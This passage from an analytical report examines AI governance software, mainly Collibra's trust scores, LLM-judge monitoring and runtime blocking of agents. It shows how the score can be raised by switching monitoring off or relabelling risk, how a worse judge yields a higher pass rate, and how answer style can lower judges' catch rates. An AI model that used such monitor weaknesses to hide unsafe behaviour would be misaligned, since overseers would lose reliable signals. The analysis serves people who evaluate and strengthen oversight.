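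The argument is plausible but incomplete. If nobody ever checked, the cheapest choice would be to buy no software. Companies that buy it often want to satisfy someone other than regulators, as did the team that filled in its templates for clients. Customers can demand more than regulators do, and some will ask for test results, but a customer satisfied with a certificate gives the seller little reason to do more.

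The argument is also easy to overstate for Europe. Employers that use CV-screening tools and the companies that sell those tools will mostly answer to national authorities, not to the EU's small unit for general-purpose models. The national authorities have not yet enforced the high-risk rules, and some may turn out to be strict.

The odds of enforcement in New York may already be rising. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client note, describes a new commissioner with a reputation for aggressive enforcement, a larger budget and staff, and a new research and analytics division. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools and plan how they would gather their compliance documents if the department contacted them. An employer with a well-kept governance platform could probably do both quickly, but it would still have a problem if its bias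 audit had the kinds of faults that state auditors found.

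## Tests, trust scores and the blocking of AI agents

Vendors' strongest reply to the criticism that their products produce paperwork is that the products now measure what AI systems do and can stop some of it. Collibra's chief executive, Felix Van de Maele, made this case in an interview covered by Gayton (2026) in *Collibra brings runtime governance to enterprise AI agents*. He said companies used to be able to rely on the judgment of people in the middle, but now that agents act by themselves, "governance has moved from documentation" and policy-setting to runtime, when an AI system is operating.

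Test results and blocked actions don't depend on what an HR manager typed into a form, so they could address criticisms that a longer questionnaire can't. How far they do so depends on what the software measures and which of the new features customers can already use.

### What Collibra sells and what it has previewed

Collibra launched AI Command Center on 6 May 2026, according to the company's *Press releases*. Collibra reports that more than 40 large companies took part in a private preview. That is decent evidence of demand, but we can't tell from it whether the product prevented anything.

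The launch included a partnership with Giskard, a French company that tests AI systems. Giskard's tests run inside the automated process that engineers use to build and release software. The results go to AI Command Center, so a reviewer could read them beside the questionnaire answers. The value of the results still depends on what somebody chose to test. For example, a test for made-up answers would not reveal that a CV-screening tool marks down applicants with gaps in their employment.

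Collibra also added questionnaires based on AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. These may prompt better questions, but a respondent can still answer many of them with an attestation.

Collibra's monitoring of deployed agents is already generally available for agents on Databricks, Microsoft Foundry, Amazon Bedrock and Google Gemini, according to its *Delivering operational trust for AI agents*. Collibra's *Operational trust for AI agents* explains that an administrator has to switch the feature on and that it works only for agents that reach Collibra through a supported connection. It would probably not monitor a CV-screening tool that runs on its vendor's own servers.

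Control Tower, also on sale, checks the catalog continuously and sends the responsible person a task when a check fails. This could catch a record with no owner within hours, while a yearly review might take months. But it doesn't test how the AI systems behave.

The features that would intervene are less mature. Collibra's *Product innovations* lists Guardian Agents, which supervise other agents and can stop them, as a preview from October 2026. Agent Contracts, the rule files that Guardian Agents read, have the same status. Yet in May Collibra's *The end-to-end control plane for AI has arrived* already promised that customers could "intervene instantly when agents deviate." Staff who spot trouble on a dashboard can intervene by hand, but promising that is weaker than promising software that stops the action automatically.

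On 5 October, Collibra announced its purchase of trail ML, which strengthens this part of its business. Besides rerunning assessments, the startup's software checks whether an AI system's controls work and blocks actions that break policy before the agent takes them, according to Stan. Collibra didn't disclose the price. It also didn't say how many customers trail ML had, so outsiders can't tell how widely companies have used the software.

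### What goes into the AI Trust Score

Collibra's AI Trust Score rates an AI system from 0 to 100. According to Collibra's announcement of the monitoring feature, LLM judges produce the score. These are language models that grade the outputs of another AI system. Collibra contrasts this method with "relying on documentation or one-off assessments."

The published formula for Collibra's trust score gives documentation a large role. According to *AI trust score*, the score is a weighted average of factors rated from 0 to 100, and a version of an agent has four of them. The documentation factor depends on whether the agent has an owner, a description and a link to a use case. Lifecycle progress depends on how many stages the agent's record has passed through. Data integrity depends on whether the record links the agent to its data and whether someone has labeled that data for personal information.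 Operational health, the only factor that concerns the agent's behavior, is the share of monitoring checks the agent passed over the last seven days.

Suppose an employer builds its own agent to rank CVs. The agent has full marks for documentation and data integrity, and 80 for reaching the fourth of five lifecycle stages. If the four factors count equally and the agent passes 60% of its monitoring checks, it scores 85. If it fails every check, it still scores 70.

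If nobody monitors the agent, Collibra leaves out operational health and averages the other three factors, which gives 93. The employer could raise the score from 85 to 93 by switching monitoring off. Leaving the factor out can be reasonable, since a new agent that nobody has used yet hasn't failed anything. Collibra's Agents dashboard also counts the agents that lack sufficient evaluation. But someone who sees only the score of 93 would think the unmonitored agent was safer.

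Collibra's announcement gives a score of 27 as an example of trust that "has eroded." The employer's agent could not fall to that score through bad behavior alone unless an administrator changed the weights. Even if the agent failed every check, its score would fall that far only if monitoring had more than seven times the weight of each other factor.

Administrators can make that change. They set the weights and choose which scores appear in red, orange or green, according to Collibra's *Edit the AI Trust Score settings*. A customer that cares most about behavior can give monitoring most of the weight. But an 85 at one company may mean something quite different from an 85 at another, so the score is a poor basis for comparing companies.

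Use cases have a separate scoring formula with five factors, and monitoring affects it only through the scores of the linked agents and models. One factor is the questionnaire's overall risk rating. A low rating is worth 100, a medium rating 50, a high rating 10 and a missing rating 0. With equal weights, an HR manager who changes the CV-screening tool's rating from high to low adds 18 points to its score without changing how the tool ranks applicants.

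Collibra's *Interpreting and improving the AI trust score of an asset* warns against moving a use case through its lifecycle early to "artificially inflate" the score. Collibra's *AI trust score* sales page presents the score partly as a measure of governance maturity, which fits the formula better than the language about judges does. The score is useful for finding incomplete records, but a manager who wants to know how an agent behaves should look at the monitoring results.

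### A "pass" means different things on different platforms

Collibra promotes the score as a single scale for agents on every platform, but its *AI monitoring for AI agents* shows that each platform supplies a different kind of result.

| Platform | What Collibra counts |
|---|---|
| Databricks | An LLM judge's verdict on an interaction |
| Azure AI Foundry | A pass or fail from Microsoft's continuous evaluation |
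| Amazon Bedrock | Calls to the agent and the technical errors they produce |
| Google Gemini | Whether the agent completed a request |
| Snowflake | Scores from evaluation runs, with 0.8 or more out of 1 as a pass |

An agent on Gemini that misread every CV could have a perfect pass rate, as long as it returned its answers without crashing. Collibra acknowledges that this signal doesn't show whether a response met a quality standard. The Snowflake figure does concern quality, but it covers only evaluation runs, not the agent's live work. A company with agents on several platforms will see a fleet-wide pass rate that averages these different measures and may be hard to interpret.

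An LLM judge sometimes returns no usable verdict because it adds extra text or gives an ambiguous answer. Collibra counts these missing verdicts against the agent, which is stricter than it had to be. If a judge passes 90 interactions, fails 2 and gives no verdict on 8, Collibra reports a pass rate of 90%, while Databricks reports about 98%.

### How a worse judge can produce a better score

When an LLM judge grades an agent's answers, the pass rate depends on the judge's mistakes as well as the agent's. Suppose an agent gives 10,000 answers, of which 100 are unsafe. The judge flags 80 of the unsafe answers, misses the other 20, and wrongly flags 2% of the 9,900 safe ones (198). It has then flagged 278 answers, so the pass rate is 97.2%.

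Now suppose the company switches to a judge that catches none of the unsafe answers and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones. This judge flags 99 answers, all of them safe, and the pass rate rises to 99.0% because every unsafe answer now passes.

The better judge is useful in practice, which is not apparent from its pass rate. Staff who read the 278 flagged answers would find 80 unsafe ones, whereas they could expect about three in 278 answers picked at random. They would also waste time on 198 false alarms, and a team that reads mostly false alarms may start to skim.

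A company can estimate how often its judge errs by giving it answers that people have already graded. A random sample of the agent's work won't contain many unsafe answers. If 1% are unsafe, 500 answers will include about five, so the company needs to collect bad examples deliberately. With both error rates in hand, it can correct the pass rate with a formula that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

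*estimated unsafe share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)*

For the better judge, this gives (2.78% − 2%) ÷ (80% − 2%), or 1%, which is correct. But when unsafe answers are rare, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can change the estimate greatly. If the company mistakenly thought the rate was 2.5%, it would estimate that only about 0.4% of the answers were unsafe, less than half the true share.

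A judge's error rates can also change without any change to the judge. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) tested how language models used as safety judges responded to changes in the style of the answers they graded. On the same dataset, the share of harmful answers that a judge missed rose by as much as 24 percentage points. With an increase that large, the judge in the example would miss 44 of the 100 unsafe answers instead of 20. The study did not test the judges that Collibra's customers use, and newer judges may be less sensitive to style. But an update that makes an agent write more politely could plausibly change its pass rate without making it safer.

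Trends are therefore more informative than levels, provided the judge and the style of the answers stay the same. If an agent's pass rate drops from 97% to 88% overnight, somebody should look into it, whatever the judge's exact error rate. Collibra advertises the trends for a similar purpose, to catch drifting agents before they cause harm.

### What blocking can and cannot do

Runtime enforcement means checking an AI system's actions as it works and blocking those that break a rule. In Collibra's design, the software generates an Agent Contract from the policies, glossary and compliance documents that the customer already keeps in Collibra. A Guardian Agent then compares each material action with the contract. It can make a violation visible, escalate it or stop the action. Collibra's *Agentic AI governance* describes a response in which the software pauses the agent, captures evidence and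 notifies the owner.

Suppose the employer's agent can email applicants, and company policy requires a recruiter to approve every rejection. A governance record can only state this policy, but software with runtime enforcement can hold back any rejection email that lacks approval. This answers the criticism that governance software only produces records, because enforcement protects the applicant even if no one reads the record.

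The software can't determine whether the recruiter read the CV before approving the rejection, or whether the employer chose the right rule. If the employer instructs the agent to prefer people with unbroken careers, an agent that ranks parents and former patients lower is following its instructions and doesn't break the contract. Somebody has to decide whether that preference is fair, and whether an agent should rank applicants at all.

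Some rules are also much easier to enforce than others. Software can check whether an approval exists or whether an agent is about to open a forbidden database, but a policy to "treat applicants fairly" gives it nothing so definite to check. The missing thresholds that Paul and Nandy found in the EU AI Act cause the same problem, because a contract generated from a vague policy must either stay vague or contain a choice that nobody at the company made. A person should read the contract before relying on it. If a language model decides whether an action fits a vague rule, it can make the same kinds of mistakes as an LLM judge.

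Blocking has drawbacks too. If the software wrongly stopped 2% of 10,000 legitimate emails, 200 applicants would wait for a reply while someone fixed the problem. Recruiters would soon ask for looser rules, and a record of who approved the change would then be useful.

### The evidence on outcomes

Official guidance has also included measurements that are wrong for the job. *Risky Analysis* (2023), a report by Kate Kaye and Pam Dixon for the World Privacy Forum, a US nonprofit research group, reviewed 18 AI governance tools from governments and international bodies and found that 38% of them mentioned, recommended or included a faulty fix. One such fix applied the four-fifths rule outside its proper setting. US employment regulators use this rule as a warning sign when one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's, but it does not work as a general test of whether an AI system is fair.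 The report also criticized the use of SHAP and LIME, two methods for estimating which inputs influenced a model's output, because their explanations can mislead.

These were mostly guides and frameworks, and none of the findings concerned Collibra's product. The findings are also three years old, and some of the tools may have improved. They are still a useful warning to a customer about to make a fairness test compulsory, because a bad test can be approved.

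Vendors, who would prefer to be judged by results, can cite a 2025 Gartner survey of 360 organizations. It found that organizations using AI governance platforms were 3.4 times as likely to report highly effective AI governance as those without them. But the organizations were rating their own governance. A respondent might call it effective because approvals are quick and the inventory is tidy, neither of which shows that fewer applicants were unfairly rejected. People who chose or run a platform also have a reason to think well of it.

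The ratio doesn't show that the platforms caused the difference, either. Suppose that 60% of well-staffed organizations have highly effective governance, that only 10% of poorly staffed ones do, and that a platform makes no difference to either group. Well-staffed organizations are more likely to buy one, so suppose they make up 80% of buyers and 10% of the rest. Then 50% of buyers have highly effective governance, against 15% of the others, so buyers are 3.3 times as likely to have it even though the platform had no effect. These numbers are invented. The platforms may well have helped, but a survey taken at a single time can't separate the two explanations.

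Gartner also reported in 2025 that organizations that regularly assess their AI systems are about three times as likely to report high business value from generative AI. This doesn't show that the assessments create the value, since a company that already earns money from AI can more easily afford to assess it. Nor does business value imply safety. A hiring agent that saves recruiters thousands of hours is valuable to the employer even if it treats some applicants unfairly.

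Collibra can also cite a ranking by Forrester, another research firm. In October 2025 it announced that Forrester had named it a "Strong Performer" in AI governance solutions, the second of four tiers, below "Leader." Forrester ranked it a Leader in data governance, its older business. Forrester's analysts compare vendors' products and strategies, which can help a buyer draw up a shortlist, but they don't compare harm among the vendors' customers. The AI governance ranking also came seven months before AI Command Center went on sale.

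Better evidence would come from comparing similar AI systems with and without a platform. A large employer could introduce the software in a randomly chosen half of its regional offices and leave the other half unchanged for a year. It could then run the same test CVs through every office's hiring tools and count the unfair rankings, the tools that staff fixed and the tools they switched off.

Counting only reported incidents would mislead the employer. An office with a good platform should notice more of its problems, so it might report 30 incidents while an office without one reports 10, even if the second office had more problems. An outside team would have to check both offices in the same way.
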